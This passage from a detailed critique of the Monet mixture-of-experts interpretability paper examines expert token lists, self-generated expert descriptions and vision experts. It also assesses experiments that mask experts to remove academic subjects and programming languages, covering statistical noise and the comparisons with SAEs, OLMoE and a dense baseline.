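The paper's appendix lists eight more experts from the 1.4B model, each labeled with an academic subject. The labels apparently come from how strongly each expert responds to exam questions in that subject, and several don't match the tokens listed for the expert. The "Economics" expert 101,512 responds mostly to "Obama". Its list also has five "Ins" tokens, all at the start of a text, in "Insider", "Insuring", "Inspector" and "Insulate". The "Math" expert 196,851 responds to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.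 Another "Math" expert, 283, responds to "mill" in "million" and "millimeters", "cent" in "centimeters" and "graph" in "graphic". The labels fit better for the "Economics" expert 190,658, which responds to currencies and large sums of money, and the "Biology" expert 234,514, which responds to plants and animals.

The "Biology" expert 168,250 is the oddest. Nine of its 19 tokens are "tort" or "ort" in "tortoise", "tortoiseshell", "torture", "tortured" and "tortilla". Five more are fragments of "suturing", "sutures", "couture", "agricultural" and "agriculture". The remaining five come from passages about endangered species. At "tort", the router has only the earlier words to distinguish "tortoise" from "tortilla", which could explain why they share an expert, but not why "couture" does too. My guess is that all 14 fragments can continue with "ure", as in "torture", "suture" and "agriculture".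 If so, the expert may help to complete words, and its link with biology may be partly a coincidence of spelling. Checking this would require the expert's output, which the lists leave out.

Fragments cause trouble elsewhere too: an expert that Park and colleagues link to toxic text responds to "id" in "idiot" but also in "idolatrous".

The lists for program code are cleaner, though they often show a piece of syntax instead of a whole language. Expert 14,661, labeled "Python", responds to the end of a quoted string just before a call such as `.format` or `.join`. Expert 77,636, labeled "JavaScript", responds to code that reads or sets an element's attribute, with scores above 94%. Four of its 19 examples contain a type cast, `(Element)node`, which is valid in Java but not in JavaScript. The expert therefore fits the single concept of attribute access better than it fits its JavaScript label.

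### Asking the model to describe its experts

Park and colleagues also let the 1.4B chat model write descriptions of its own experts, using a method that other researchers had applied to the hidden values of ordinary language models. It has three steps:

1. Collect the tokens that activate the expert and average their vectors.
2. Insert the average into a question that asks for the meaning of the word X, in the place of X.
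3. Let the model complete an answer that begins with "The meaning of the word X is".

The method needs no second, larger model to write the explanations. Park and colleagues give two examples, and neither is precise.

For Expert 232,717, every listed token is "age" at the end of "cartilage", but the descriptions are about body tissue, so the averaged vectors must carry information from the earlier parts of the word. Two of the four descriptions describe a thin, protective membrane, one a substance that supports cells and tissues, and one a fibrous outer layer of cells in animals, plants and fungi. A reader who saw only these descriptions probably wouldn't guess "cartilage". The average vector may stand for something vaguer, such as connective tissue, or the model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, may be poor at definitions. Asking the same model to define the word "cartilage" would help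 to distinguish these explanations.

For Expert 51, labelled "Expertise", seven of the nine tokens come from the heading "Expertise:" in what looks like a list of scientists. All five descriptions are of a person, such as someone with a valuable skill.

Even an accurate description would add little to the token lists, because the method uses the same tokens. It describes what activates an expert without using the expert's weights or output. Park and colleagues concede that they have demonstrated the method only qualitatively and that how to measure its quality remains an open question.

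### Experts that respond to words and pictures

Park and colleagues used VisionMonet to test whether experts keep their concepts when the model learns to handle images. They made it by training the chat model further on images paired with text, following the recipe of LLaVA, an earlier vision-language model. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, turns each image into 196 vectors, one for each patch in a 14 × 14 grid. VisionMonet processes these vectors as if they were tokens, so the router, whose keys stayed frozen, scores experts for an image patch just as it does for a word.

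The researchers then picked out the pictures and words that scored highest for the same expert. They show twelve experts, with labels such as "Green", "Purple", "Sunlight", "Dogs", "Bridges" and "Wafer", and conclude that an expert's concept covers both pictures and words.

Some of the text lists reflect an abstract concept. In passages about plane crashes and altitudes, the "Aviation" expert, 250,250, responds to digits and to words such as "in" and "over". Other lists reflect a word more than an idea. The "Green" expert responds to "green" in "greenhouse", on a golf course and in a brand name, and the "Black" expert responds to the start of "blackmail". One third of the tokens for the "Bridges" expert come from text about craters, a crag, a hollow tree and the Matterhorn, so "landmarks" might be a better label.

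It's unclear how much of the match between words and pictures comes from Monet. CLIP has learned to give a picture of a dog and the word "dog" similar vectors, and further training can move the picture's vectors to where the frozen keys already respond to dogs. Training the dense baseline the same way and looking for neurons that respond to both the word and the picture would show what the experts add. Park and colleagues also describe concepts such as green and purple as mutually exclusive, but don't report how the "Purple" expert scores on green pictures.

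### What a list of top tokens leaves out

The figures show 40 experts from five models. Sixteen belong to the 1.4B base model, which has 1,572,864 numbered experts in its six routing groups. That works out to about one in 98,000 of the model's experts. Park and colleagues don't explain how they chose most of the published examples. If they picked the clearest cases, the typical expert is harder to interpret than these examples suggest.

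The lists also show only the tokens on which each expert scored highest. In the seven-token example given earlier, about 55 experts per token scored above 1% in one routing group. If all experts were used equally, each would score above 1% about 210 times in a million tokens, and a list of ten would show the top 5% of those cases. This estimate is rough because it is based on only seven tokens. At a score of 20%, the "U.S. States" expert might also respond to Canadian provinces or to any place after a comma, and the published list would look the same.

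The lists don't show how many other experts respond to the same concept. A dozen experts might respond to the names of U.S. states, for instance, with one covering abbreviations in datelines and another covering full names. Removing Expert 73,329 would then leave most of the model's knowledge of state names in place, even though the entries on its list all fit one concept.

Finally, a routing score doesn't show what the expert computes. Herbst and colleagues, who compared the neurons of mixture-of-experts and dense models, point out that an expert can be selected for a token and still output almost nothing. They therefore multiply the routing weight by the length of the expert's output vector, gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, to measure how far the expert moves the token's vector. The problem is worse in Monet, where one score covers four networks and some might output almost nothing.

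### Tests that could settle the question

Three kinds of test would go further than selected lists.

Scoring an explanation replaces the reader's judgement with a number. One language model writes a label from some of an expert's examples, and a second model uses only that label to distinguish new examples of the expert from examples of others. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted examples that belong to the expert) and recall (the share of the expert's examples that are accepted). With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a scorer that accepts everything gets an F1 of 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

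A test of Monet would have to draw experts at random and examples from the whole range of scores. Even 200 experts would give a useful estimate. If 160 of them each stood for a single concept, the share among all experts would probably be between about 74% and 86% (arithmetic).

Sparse probing starts from the concept instead. A researcher labels thousands of tokens by whether they are part of a U.S. state name, then checks how well a single expert's routing score predicts the labels. For Expert 73,329, low precision would mean that it also responds to other things, and low recall would mean that other experts share the concept. With 262,144 experts to choose from, some will predict the labels well by chance, so the researcher must choose the expert on one part of the data and test it on another.

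Monet also needs the check on pairs described earlier, to find out whether a concept belongs to an expert or to one of its pieces. The Bayesian expert, for example, joins pieces 105 and 376. If a head kept 32 pieces per side, used all pieces equally often and chose the two sides independently, these two would appear together on about one token in 256. If they appear together in text about statistics much more often than expected from how often each is used there, the concept belongs to the pair. If most of the experts that contain piece 105 also have "Bayesian" at the top of their lists, the concept belongs to the piece. The same comparison for two whole experts that often fire together would show whether they act as a unit.

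### Results for other mixture-of-experts models

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) ran tests of this kind on toy networks like those first used to demonstrate superposition. Each network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. One was dense, and the others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with 20% to 25% of the experts active at a time. Superposition decreased as the number of experts rose, with the dense network storing the most features per dimension. The dense network also recovered the features more accurately, but the gap narrowed with more experts.

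The work of Chaudhari and colleagues supports the idea behind Monet, with two reservations. By "more monosemantic" they mean less superposition, and they don't require a neuron or expert to match a nameable concept. Their experts also have separate weights, so features in different experts can't interfere. Each Monet expert shares its halves with other experts, so features in different experts could interfere.

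In another set of toy networks, Chaudhari and colleagues found that in a middle range, when features were absent about 48% to 70% of the time, some solutions were clean and others superposed, with comparable error. In that range, training for good predictions alone doesn't push a model towards clean experts.

Herbst and colleagues applied scored explanations to real language models. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B and three of Qwen3-30B, which comes to roughly 1,100 experts. For each expert, they searched two million tokens for the 40 short passages in which its output was largest. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a one-sentence label from 20 of these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely. A second run of the same model then used the label to tell ten of the remaining passages from ten belonging to other experts. Most experts scored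 above 0.8. Those in Qwen3, which activates the smallest share of its experts, often scored above 0.9.

The failed OLMoE labels resemble Monet's doubtful ones. One expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.", but it also completed ordinary words and web addresses, and the label scored 0.46. Another was labeled as responding to brands and technical terms, but it actually responds to tokens that follow beginnings such as "up", "off" and "we", and its label scored 0.38. Both mistakes showed up in the scores, but a reader of the top examples could easily have missed them.

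Herbst and colleagues then checked whether the labels predict what the experts do. For each of 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts, they used only the label to write 20 sentences, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. In most cases the expert was among the eight experts in its layer that contributed most to the target word, and it was often the top one. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

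That 80% is weak evidence by itself, because OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token, so the average expert is inactive 87.5% of the time. The results on matching sentences are the real evidence. No similar results exist for Monet. They would show, for instance, whether the "tort" expert promotes "ure".

A second study, *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey examined six mixture-of-experts models with 32 to 128 experts per layer. They argue that single experts have several meanings, but that the *sequence* of experts a token passes through has one. They took about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text, recorded each token's top expert in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b, and grouped the tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with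 much the same meaning, and another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages. In Qwen3-30B, colons followed different paths in Python code, before a list or explanation, and in times of day.

With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion (32⁹) possible paths, so it would be surprising if tokens that share a path had nothing in common. Ye and colleagues split each token's vector into the part that affects the choice of expert and the part that doesn't, and grouped tokens by each part. In both cases, at least 95% of the groups passed an automated check for interpretability. The more useful result is that groups based on the part that doesn't affect routing were nearly all repeats of one token, with 1.1 different tokens out of ten on average, compared with 4.3 for the part that does. A list can therefore look clean simply because it repeats a word.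 By this measure, Monet's "U.S. States" list, with eight different tokens out of ten, is much stronger evidence of a single concept than the "Cartilage" list, with one out of eight.

The two studies can both be right, because they cover different parts of an expert's range. Herbst and colleagues took their examples from the 40 passages with the largest outputs out of 62,500, or less than 0.1%. Ye and colleagues followed every token in their sample, including those on which an expert does little. An expert can have a clear specialty where its output is largest and process a mixture the rest of the time. Monet's published lists come from the largest outputs, so even if every list showed a single concept, they would support only the claim that experts specialize there.

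None of the three studies tested Monet. Those by Chaudhari and colleagues and by Herbst and colleagues cite it as related work, and the models in Ye and colleagues' study have at most 128 experts per layer. Their results don't transfer directly, since a Monet layer has about 2,000 times as many experts as a Qwen3 layer, and its experts share all their weights. But Park and colleagues have released the trained models, so other researchers could run the same tests on them.

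## Can removing experts remove an academic subject?

MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, covers 57 subjects, so it is convenient for testing whether a model can lose its knowledge of one field and keep the rest. Park and colleagues grouped the subjects into the 14 categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. These are 13 fields, such as biology and law, and "Other". For each category, they identified the experts that seemed to belong to it, masked them by setting their routing scores to zero, and tested the model on all the questions again.

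The test used the 1.4B model. Its scores before masking average 35.2% over the 14 areas (calculated from the area scores), which matches the VD version's published score without examples in the prompt.

### Assigning experts to subjects

An expert belongs to an area if its routing probability there is at least twice its probability in the next most active area. If pₑ(s) is the routing probability of expert e on text from area s, the condition is

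pₑ(s) ≥ 2 × pₑ(s′) for every other area s′

For example, an expert with an average score of 0.006% on biology questions, 0.003% on health questions and lower scores on all other subjects would count as a biology expert. If its score on health questions were 0.004%, it would count as a generalist and stay in the model no matter which subject was being removed.

Under this rule, an expert on cell biology that is equally active in biology and health belongs to neither area, so knowledge that two fields share remains when either field's experts are removed. The rule also ignores how active an expert is overall, so one that rarely contributes can qualify by passing the ratio test, while a very active one with a ratio of 1.9 doesn't.

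Of the model's 1,572,864 numbered experts, 497,857 (32%) passed. They are more common late in the model. By my calculation, 39% of the experts in layers 17 to 20 belong to an area, compared with 24% in layers 5 to 8. History has by far the most, with 118,407, and "Other" has the fewest, with 11,045. Many of MMLU's history questions quote an old document, so I suspect history leads because its questions contain longer and more unusual text than those of other fields.

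The number of questions per area also ranges from 145 in engineering to 2,343 in "Other", which makes the rule unreliable for small areas. On the rough estimate from earlier, an expert that the router uses as often as any other scores above 1% about 210 times in a million tokens. If an engineering question and its four options take up about 50 tokens, the 145 questions contain about 7,250 tokens, and a typical expert would score above 1% on only one or two of those tokens. One or two more can double an expert's engineering average. Engineering received 24,183 experts, more than twice as many as "Other", although it has only a sixteenth as many questions. Some of this difference is expected because "Other" mixes unrelated subjects, but some of the engineering experts probably qualified by chance.

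### Which questions chose the experts?

Park and colleagues don't name the text on which they measured the routing probabilities. They report that OLMoE, one of their comparison models, had no specialised experts "in any domains in MMLU" by the same criterion, which suggests that they used MMLU questions. They don't say whether these came from the test set or from the benchmark's smaller development and validation sets. Their repository has code for reading an expert's routing scores, but no masking script that would show which text they used.

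If the experts were chosen using the test questions, both halves of the result would be easier to obtain. An expert that responds to the wording of one history passage would count as a history expert, and masking it would hurt the model on that passage without affecting its general knowledge of history. The target drop (the performance lost in the subject whose experts were masked) would then overstate how much of the subject the model had lost.

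Choosing and testing the experts on the same questions would make the side drop, the average loss in the other 13 areas, too small. The rule selects experts that are at most half as active on every other area's questions, so masking them is unlikely to do much harm on those questions. On new text, some of these experts would also be active in other fields. Choosing the experts on one half of the questions and testing on the other half would avoid both problems.

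Park and colleagues also measured accuracy drops in other subjects only on MMLU. They reran all eight of their general benchmarks after masking experts tied to toxic text, but report no such test after masking experts tied to an academic subject.

### Scores before and after masking

The last column of this table is calculated, not measured. It compares each drop with how far the original score was above the 25% chance level.

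| Area | Experts masked | Before | After | Target drop | Average change in other areas | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 39,551 | 40.46% | 35.80% | 4.66 | −0.42 | 30% |
| Business | 24,234 | 47.51% | 42.90% | 4.61 | −0.05 | 20% |
| Chemistry | 30,155 | 29.56% | 24.08% | 5.49 | −0.28 | all |
| Computer science | 28,766 | 28.30% | 27.25% | 1.05 | −0.51 | 32% |
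| Economics | 27,001 | 31.26% | 28.94% | 2.32 | −0.08 | 37% |
| Engineering | 24,183 | 33.79% | 29.66% | 4.14 | −0.06 | 47% |
| Health | 62,398 | 38.54% | 35.33% | 3.21 | +0.04 | 24% |
| History | 118,407 | 39.29% | 37.16% | 2.14 | −0.21 | 15% |
| Law | 47,179 | 32.08% | 31.27% | 0.81 | −0.20 | 11% |
| Mathematics | 17,787 | 25.33% | 22.23% | 3.10 | +0.03 | nothing to lose |
| Other | 11,045 | 37.22% | 36.85% | 0.37 | −0.02 | 3% |
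| Philosophy | 26,863 | 37.86% | 36.35% | 1.50 | −0.24 | 12% |
| Physics | 22,594 | 31.30% | 30.09% | 1.20 | −0.28 | 19% |
| Psychology | 17,694 | 39.93% | 37.34% | 2.59 | −0.21 | 17% |

Masking a subject's experts lowers the score in that subject by 2.7 points on average, and in other subjects by 0.2 points. No drop in another subject is much above half a point, so the masked experts clearly matter more for their own subject than for the rest.

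But the model keeps most of its performance in each subject. Excluding mathematics, masking removed about 24% of its above-chance score in the target areas. Its biology score fell from 15.5 points above chance to 10.8, so masking did not fully remove the subject.

The number of experts removed doesn't predict how far the score falls either, as the correlation across the 14 areas is about zero (arithmetic). History lost 118,407 experts, or 7.5% of the total, and its score fell by 2.14 points. Chemistry lost a quarter as many, and its score fell by 5.49 points. The remaining history knowledge may be stored in generalist experts, which the rule never removes, or in parts of the model outside the experts. Many of the history experts may also have contributed so little that removing them had no effect.

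Averaging over 13 areas also hides some larger side effects. Masking the chemistry experts lowered biology by 2.4 points, half as much as masking the biology experts did, and masking the biology experts lowered health by 1.9. These losses are plausible because the fields overlap. Others are harder to explain, such as the 2.1-point drop in engineering from masking the business experts.

### How much of this could be chance?

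Mathematics is the clearest case of a drop that lost knowledge can't explain. The model scored 25.33% before masking, a third of a point above the 25% chance level, so it had almost no measurable knowledge to lose. Its score then fell to 22.23%. A score below 25% has to come from luck or from a change in which options the model prefers when it is guessing. The same applies to the last 0.92 points of the 5.49-point drop in chemistry, which took the model from 4.56 points above chance to 0.92 below. Park and colleagues nevertheless count both drops in full as lost knowledge.

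Engineering shows how few answers can lie behind a drop. With 145 questions, each is worth 0.69 points, so the fall from 33.79% to 29.66% is a fall from 49 correct answers to 43. If we treat the questions as a random sample of all the engineering questions someone might ask, the standard error of the first score is

√(0.338 × 0.662 / 145) = 0.039

or 3.9 points. The model's accuracy on a very large set of such questions could therefore be anywhere from about 26% to 42%. In "Other", with 2,343 questions, the standard error is about one point, which is still more than the target drop of 0.37.

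This calculation overstates the uncertainty in comparing the two runs, because the model answered the same 145 questions both times. The uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. If masking turned b correct answers wrong and c wrong answers right, then b − c = 6, and the standard error of this difference is roughly √(b + c) questions. That is 3.2 questions with 8 lost and 2 gained, and 4.5 with 13 lost and 7 gained. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes were equally likely in both directions. It is 11% for 8 against 2, 7% for 7 against 1, and 3% for 6 against 0. So the engineering result passes the usual 5% threshold only if masking corrected no answers. The published figures don't include b and c.

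The other 13 columns of the full results give a better idea of the noise, because they show how the engineering score changed when experts from a different field were masked. The model lost between zero and three engineering questions each time, 1.6 on average (arithmetic). The loss of six from masking the engineering experts is twice the largest of these losses, which is better evidence than the sign test alone gives.

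Across all 14 areas, the same check shows that performance fell most in 13 of them when their own experts were masked. The exception, "Other", lost slightly more when the economics experts were masked. If the labels meant nothing, we would expect about one match. Individual drops such as those in law, physics and computer science are too small to trust, but a pattern this regular isn't luck. It shows that the experts the rule selects are tied to the questions in their area. If those same questions were used to select the experts, though, we can't tell whether the experts are tied to the subject or just to those questions.

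### The comparison with Gemma's autoencoders

Park and colleagues compared Monet with three other models. The first is Gemma 2 2B with SAEs of about 262,000 features, close to Monet's number of experts. They assigned features to areas using what they call the SAE logit values, then suppressed the features of one area at a time. Suppressing an area's features lowered accuracy in that area compared with the unchanged Gemma, except in chemistry, where accuracy barely changed.

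The full results show why. These are the biology scores:

| Condition | Biology score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unchanged | 53.83% |
| With SAEs inserted, nothing suppressed | 49.14% |
| With SAEs inserted, biology features suppressed | 49.33% |

The reported target drop of 4.50 points is the difference between the first row and the last. All of it comes from reconstruction error, because inserting the SAEs lowered the score by 4.69 points and suppressing the biology features then raised it by 0.19.

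Suppressing an area's features lowered the score in that area by 0.27 points on average and in the other areas by 0.05, compared with the scores after insertion (calculated). The score rose in five areas. The largest drops were 1.72 points in mathematics and 1.22 in business.

Park and colleagues correctly attribute the broad damage to incomplete reconstruction. They also treat it as evidence that Monet removes knowledge more precisely, but this doesn't follow, because the Gemma experiment removed almost no knowledge and so left no side effects of removal to compare. The removed features may have been the wrong ones, or too few to matter. We can't tell which, because Park and colleagues give the share of units removed from Monet and from the dense baseline, but not from the SAEs.

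### OLMoE and the dense baseline

The other two comparisons are more informative because both models did lose knowledge. All the figures in this table are calculated from the full results. The last column counts the areas where masking the area's own units did more damage than masking any other area's.

| Model | Score before | Average target drop | Average side drop | Own masking hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
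| Monet 1.4B VD | 35.2% | 2.66 | 0.18 | 13 of 14 |
| OLMoE | 43.1% | 4.91 | 2.21 | 6 of 14 |
| Dense 1.3B | 35.5% | 2.23 | 1.09 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma, measured from before the SAEs | 43.4% | 4.18 | 3.97 | 2 of 14 |
| Gemma, measured from after the SAEs | 39.5% | 0.27 | 0.05 | 2 of 14 |

Monet loses about 15 points in the target area for each point it loses elsewhere, compared with about two for OLMoE and the dense model. It is the only one of the four whose results look like the removal of a subject. In OLMoE, masking for law lowered the law score by 8.0 points, but it also lowered "Other" by 8.9 and biology by 6.7. In the dense model, masking for history lowered history by 6.4 points and biology by 8.0.

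But these gaps combine differences between the models with differences in how the units were chosen. The twofold rule found no specialised experts in OLMoE, whose routing was spread evenly over the subjects, so Park and colleagues instead removed the expert that was most often the most active one in each area. Monet's rule excludes any expert that is nearly as active elsewhere, whereas an expert that leads in law could also lead in five other fields. We should therefore expect the rule used for OLMoE to cause large drops in other subjects, whatever the model.

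The twofold rule found nothing in OLMoE, which is unsurprising because Herbst and colleagues found that ordinary experts specialise in narrow tasks, not broad fields. They also point out that what counts as a "domain" for a language model is an open question. To avoid relying on school subjects, they defined domains from the model itself, grouping the words in its vocabulary by their output vectors, which the model uses to turn its final result into a prediction. They then checked whether the router sent an expert text from one group and whether the expert promoted words from that group. By that standard, an OLMoE expert could be highly specialised and still be useless for removing law. The OLMoE result therefore shows that its experts don't divide up by exam subject, but it is only weak evidence about whether they are specialised.

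The two models also differ in training. OLMoE's starting average of 43.1% matches the version trained on 5 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Monet was trained on, and its higher starting score could fall further. As a share of their scores above chance, the two models lost about the same amount in the target areas, 27% for OLMoE and 26% for Monet, but in the other areas OLMoE lost 12% and Monet 2% (my calculation).

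The dense model is the best match for Monet, with nearly the same size and starting score. In this model, Park and colleagues selected hidden neurons by the output of the feedforward network's first layer instead of by routing scores. Routing scores are never negative, so "twice as high" has a clear meaning. The dense model's nonlinearity, GELU, can give negative values, and a neuron's average can be close to zero, which makes ratios unstable. Park and colleagues don't explain how their selection dealt with this.

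On average, 6% of the dense model's neurons counted as specialised in each area, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts. Park and colleagues take the higher share as a sign of entangled features. But it also means that they switched off nearly three times as large a share of the dense model, which would increase the drop in other areas even if its neurons were as specialised as Monet's experts. Monet's history result weakens this objection somewhat, because masking 7.5% of the experts lowered scores in the other areas by only 0.21 points. It doesn't remove the objection, because the masked experts may have carried little routing weight, in which case masking them removed much less than 7.5% of the computation.

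The dense model's engineering score rose by 2.1 points, or three questions, when the engineering neurons were switched off, and by 2.8 points when the chemistry neurons were switched off. Its mathematics score started at 22.18%, below chance, and rose by 1.6 points. These are further examples of how much scores in small or poorly known subjects vary randomly.

### What a fair comparison would need

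The first requirement is to measure every method from the same starting point, the model just before the removal. For the SAEs, this means either measuring from the score after the SAE is inserted or using the edit described earlier, which avoids the reconstruction error.

Park and colleagues tried only one threshold, a factor of two. A lower factor would remove more experts and probably increase both the target drop and the side drop, and a higher factor would do the reverse. A fair comparison would therefore test several thresholds for each method and compare the side drops at the same target drop. For example, removing fewer neurons from the dense model would presumably reduce its side drop, but might reduce its target drop just as fast. Without results at several thresholds, we can't tell whether Monet's advantage is as large as the ratio of 15 to 2 suggests.

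For each area, the paper also needs a control that masks randomly chosen experts with the same total routing weight as the experts removed for that area. Masking the experts for the other 13 areas partly serves as a control, but those sets range from 11,045 to 118,407 experts and contain only specialised ones.

The test needs to be more sensitive. Multiple-choice accuracy changes only when the model's top-ranked option changes. The probability the model gives to the correct option, or its prediction loss on textbooks in the field, would show smaller changes, even in subjects such as mathematics where the model is mostly guessing. A stronger model would also help. The 1.4B model is only about ten points above chance on MMLU, so completely removing an average subject would lower its accuracy on that subject by only about ten points.

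The most difficult question is what score would count as complete removal. It needn't be 25%, because a model that had never read any biology might still answer some biology questions from its knowledge of chemistry and health. *DEMix Layers* (2021) offers a way to measure this. In that design, each feedforward layer has one expert for each source of text, such as legal documents or Reddit, and during training each text goes to the expert for its source. The researchers switched off one expert at a time and compared the result with a second model, which they trained from scratch without that source. They measured perplexity, so higher numbers are worse:

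| Test text | All experts | Expert switched off | Never trained on this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of eight sources | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

In *DEMix Layers*, switching off an expert caused, by calculation, an average of 83% of the loss that came from never training on the text. For web text it did more damage than leaving the source out of training, so removing an expert can also do too much damage. *DEMix Layers* had an advantage over Monet because its designers chose in advance which expert would learn from which source, whereas Monet's router has to learn such divisions in training.

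The same comparison for Monet would need a second 1.4B model trained on FineWeb-Edu without the biology texts. If that model scored about 36% on the biology questions, masking 39,551 experts removed nearly everything Monet had learned from biology texts. If it scored 27%, most of that knowledge is still there. The experiment would require another 100 billion tokens of training for each subject tested. It would also require reliably filtering one field out of general web text, which Park and colleagues describe as challenging.

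## Can removing experts remove a programming language?

Park and colleagues also tried to remove programming languages from CodeMonet, the 1.4B version trained on code from StarCoderData, a filtered collection of openly licensed source files. They call this test "multilingual masking", though none of their masking tests involves a natural language such as French or Korean. They chose the experts for each language by how skewed their routing scores were, as in the subject test, and masked them one language at a time.

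### How the benchmark works

The test used MultiPL-E, a benchmark in which a model writes working programs. It builds on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems (Cassano, Gouwar et al., *MultiPL-E*, 2022). Each prompt contains the first line of a function, a comment describing what it should do and, usually, a few examples. One problem asks for the largest negative and smallest positive integers in a list. The model writes the rest of the function, and the program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test.

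Small translation programs convert the first line, the comment and the tests into other languages. A few problems are left out because they contain Python helper functions or use types that some languages lack. Each language therefore has nearly the same set of about 160 problems.

The score is pass@100, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Park and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem. The standard method then calculates how likely it is that 100 programs drawn at random from the 200 include a correct one. If c of the 200 are correct, this is

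pass@100 = 1 − C(200 − c, 100) / C(200, 100)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One correct program in 200 gives a problem a score of 50%, two give 75% and ten give 99.9% (arithmetic). So pass@100 shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, but not how reliably it does so.

Park and colleagues used a version of MultiPL-E that covers 22 languages. They tested masking on the six in which CodeMonet scored highest: Python, JavaScript, Java, PHP, C++ and Lua.

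### Scores before and after masking

The percentages of experts and of scores lost are arithmetic from the published figures. Drops are in percentage points.

| Language | Experts masked | Share of all experts | Before | After | Target drop | Share of score lost | Average side drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | 3.6% | 31.64% | 1.06% | 30.6 | 97% | 1.1 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 3.4% | 28.17% | 1.55% | 26.6 | 94% | 1.1 |
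| Lua | 48,621 | 3.1% | 16.97% | 1.24% | 15.7 | 93% | 0.6 |
| Java | 81,945 | 5.2% | 28.74% | 8.37% | 20.4 | 71% | 1.8 |
| C++ | 64,619 | 4.1% | 27.39% | 12.19% | 15.2 | 55% | 1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 11.1% | 30.40% | 21.33% | 9.1 | 30% | 1.4 |

Removing the experts for Python, PHP or Lua almost eliminates the model's ability to write that language. The masked model's Python score of 1.06% over about 160 problems equals about 1.7 problems, and any problem with at least one correct program adds at least half a problem to that total. By this calculation, the model solved at most three Python problems in about 32,000 attempts.

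The language test gives much stronger evidence than the subject test. A model that can't write Python scores close to zero, so correct guesses don't hide the loss. All six languages started well above zero, so their scores had room to fall. The smallest drop from masking a language's own experts, in JavaScript, was about 15 problems, whereas the engineering result in the subject test depended on six questions. Every language also lost more from masking its own experts than from masking those of any other language.

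The translated problems also help because their content is the same in every language, whereas the biology and law questions in the subject test differ in difficulty and wording as well as in field. After masking, the model fails nearly every problem in Python but solves about as many in Java as before, so its general ability to solve such problems is largely intact.

However, the ratio of target drop to side drop is about 15 to 1 in both tests (my calculation). For programming languages, the target drop averages 19.6 points and the side drop 1.3, each about seven times as large as for the subjects.

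Masking one language's experts also lowered 26 of the 30 scores in the other languages, which is too consistent to be noise. Some of these drops were large. Masking the Java experts lowered the Python score by 5.3 points, a sixth of its value, and masking the Python experts lowered the Lua score by 2.9 of its 17 points.

The side drops may also understate the damage. If the model solved a problem in 60 of 200 attempts before masking and in 10 afterwards, its pass@100 would barely change, but a user who asked for one program would get a correct one far less often. Pass@1, the success rate of single attempts, would show this, but Park and colleagues report only pass@100.

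The choice of languages probably helped as well. The six languages tested don't include TypeScript, which extends JavaScript, or C#, which closely resembles Java. Both are in MultiPL-E, and they are probably the languages that masking JavaScript or Java would damage most.

As with the subjects, the paper doesn't identify the text used to measure the routing scores, so the experts may not have been chosen independently of the test.

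### Why did the largest removal have the smallest effect?

The three languages with the fewest masked experts lost over 90% of their scores, while the three with the most masked experts lost less. JavaScript is the extreme case, with three times as many experts masked as Python and 70% of its score kept.

One reason may be that JavaScript, Java and C++ have similar syntax, including braces, semicolons and loops. Under the twofold rule, an expert that handles loops in all three languages stays in the model. Python marks its blocks by indentation, Lua closes them with the word `end`, and PHP puts a dollar sign before every variable, so these languages need more experts of their own.

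Work on ordinary models supports this explanation. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for language-specific neurons in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found it hard to isolate any for languages whose internal representations closely match those of several others, such as C# and Java.

But shared syntax should leave JavaScript with few experts of its own, and it has 175,082, more than twice as many as Java, the next highest. JavaScript may have so many because of what its files are about. Park and colleagues show two JavaScript experts. One is the expert for web page attributes described earlier, and the other responds to touch events, script tags, vector graphics and tools for building websites. Solving a benchmark problem about a list of integers requires none of this. If many of the JavaScript experts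 deal with web pages, masking them removes a lot of what is typical of JavaScript but little of what the benchmark tests.

JavaScript also doesn't require type declarations, and by default it accepts variables that the program never declared. A model that fell back on generic code with braces and loops would often still produce a working JavaScript program, whereas a Java or C++ compiler would reject code without type declarations.

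These explanations are conjectures, but we could test the one about web pages by measuring how much routing weight the masked experts receive while the model solves the benchmark problems. If the JavaScript experts receive less weight than the Python experts, even though there are more of them, then the JavaScript experts matter mainly for other kinds of code.

### What the masked model writes instead

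Park and colleagues print three Python problems with CodeMonet's answers before and after they masked the Python experts. The original answers are short and correct. The answers after masking are:

- **Are any two numbers in a list closer than a threshold?** The model writes a shell script that starts a database, a web server and Flask, a Python framework for websites.
- **Return the length of a string.** The model writes a C-style `main` function that calls `strlen` on the two example strings from the prompt. It isn't valid C, because it uses Python's `print` and leaves out a semicolon.
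- **Return the MD5 hash of a text (a kind of digital fingerprint).** The model adds another example to the documentation, then a copyright notice, and never writes the function.

None of the answers attempts a Python solution. But the model retains some knowledge related to Python, since the shell script contains a plausible command for starting Flask. In the second answer, the model reuses the prompt's examples, and the function's name may have pushed it towards C, where `strlen` is the standard string-length function.

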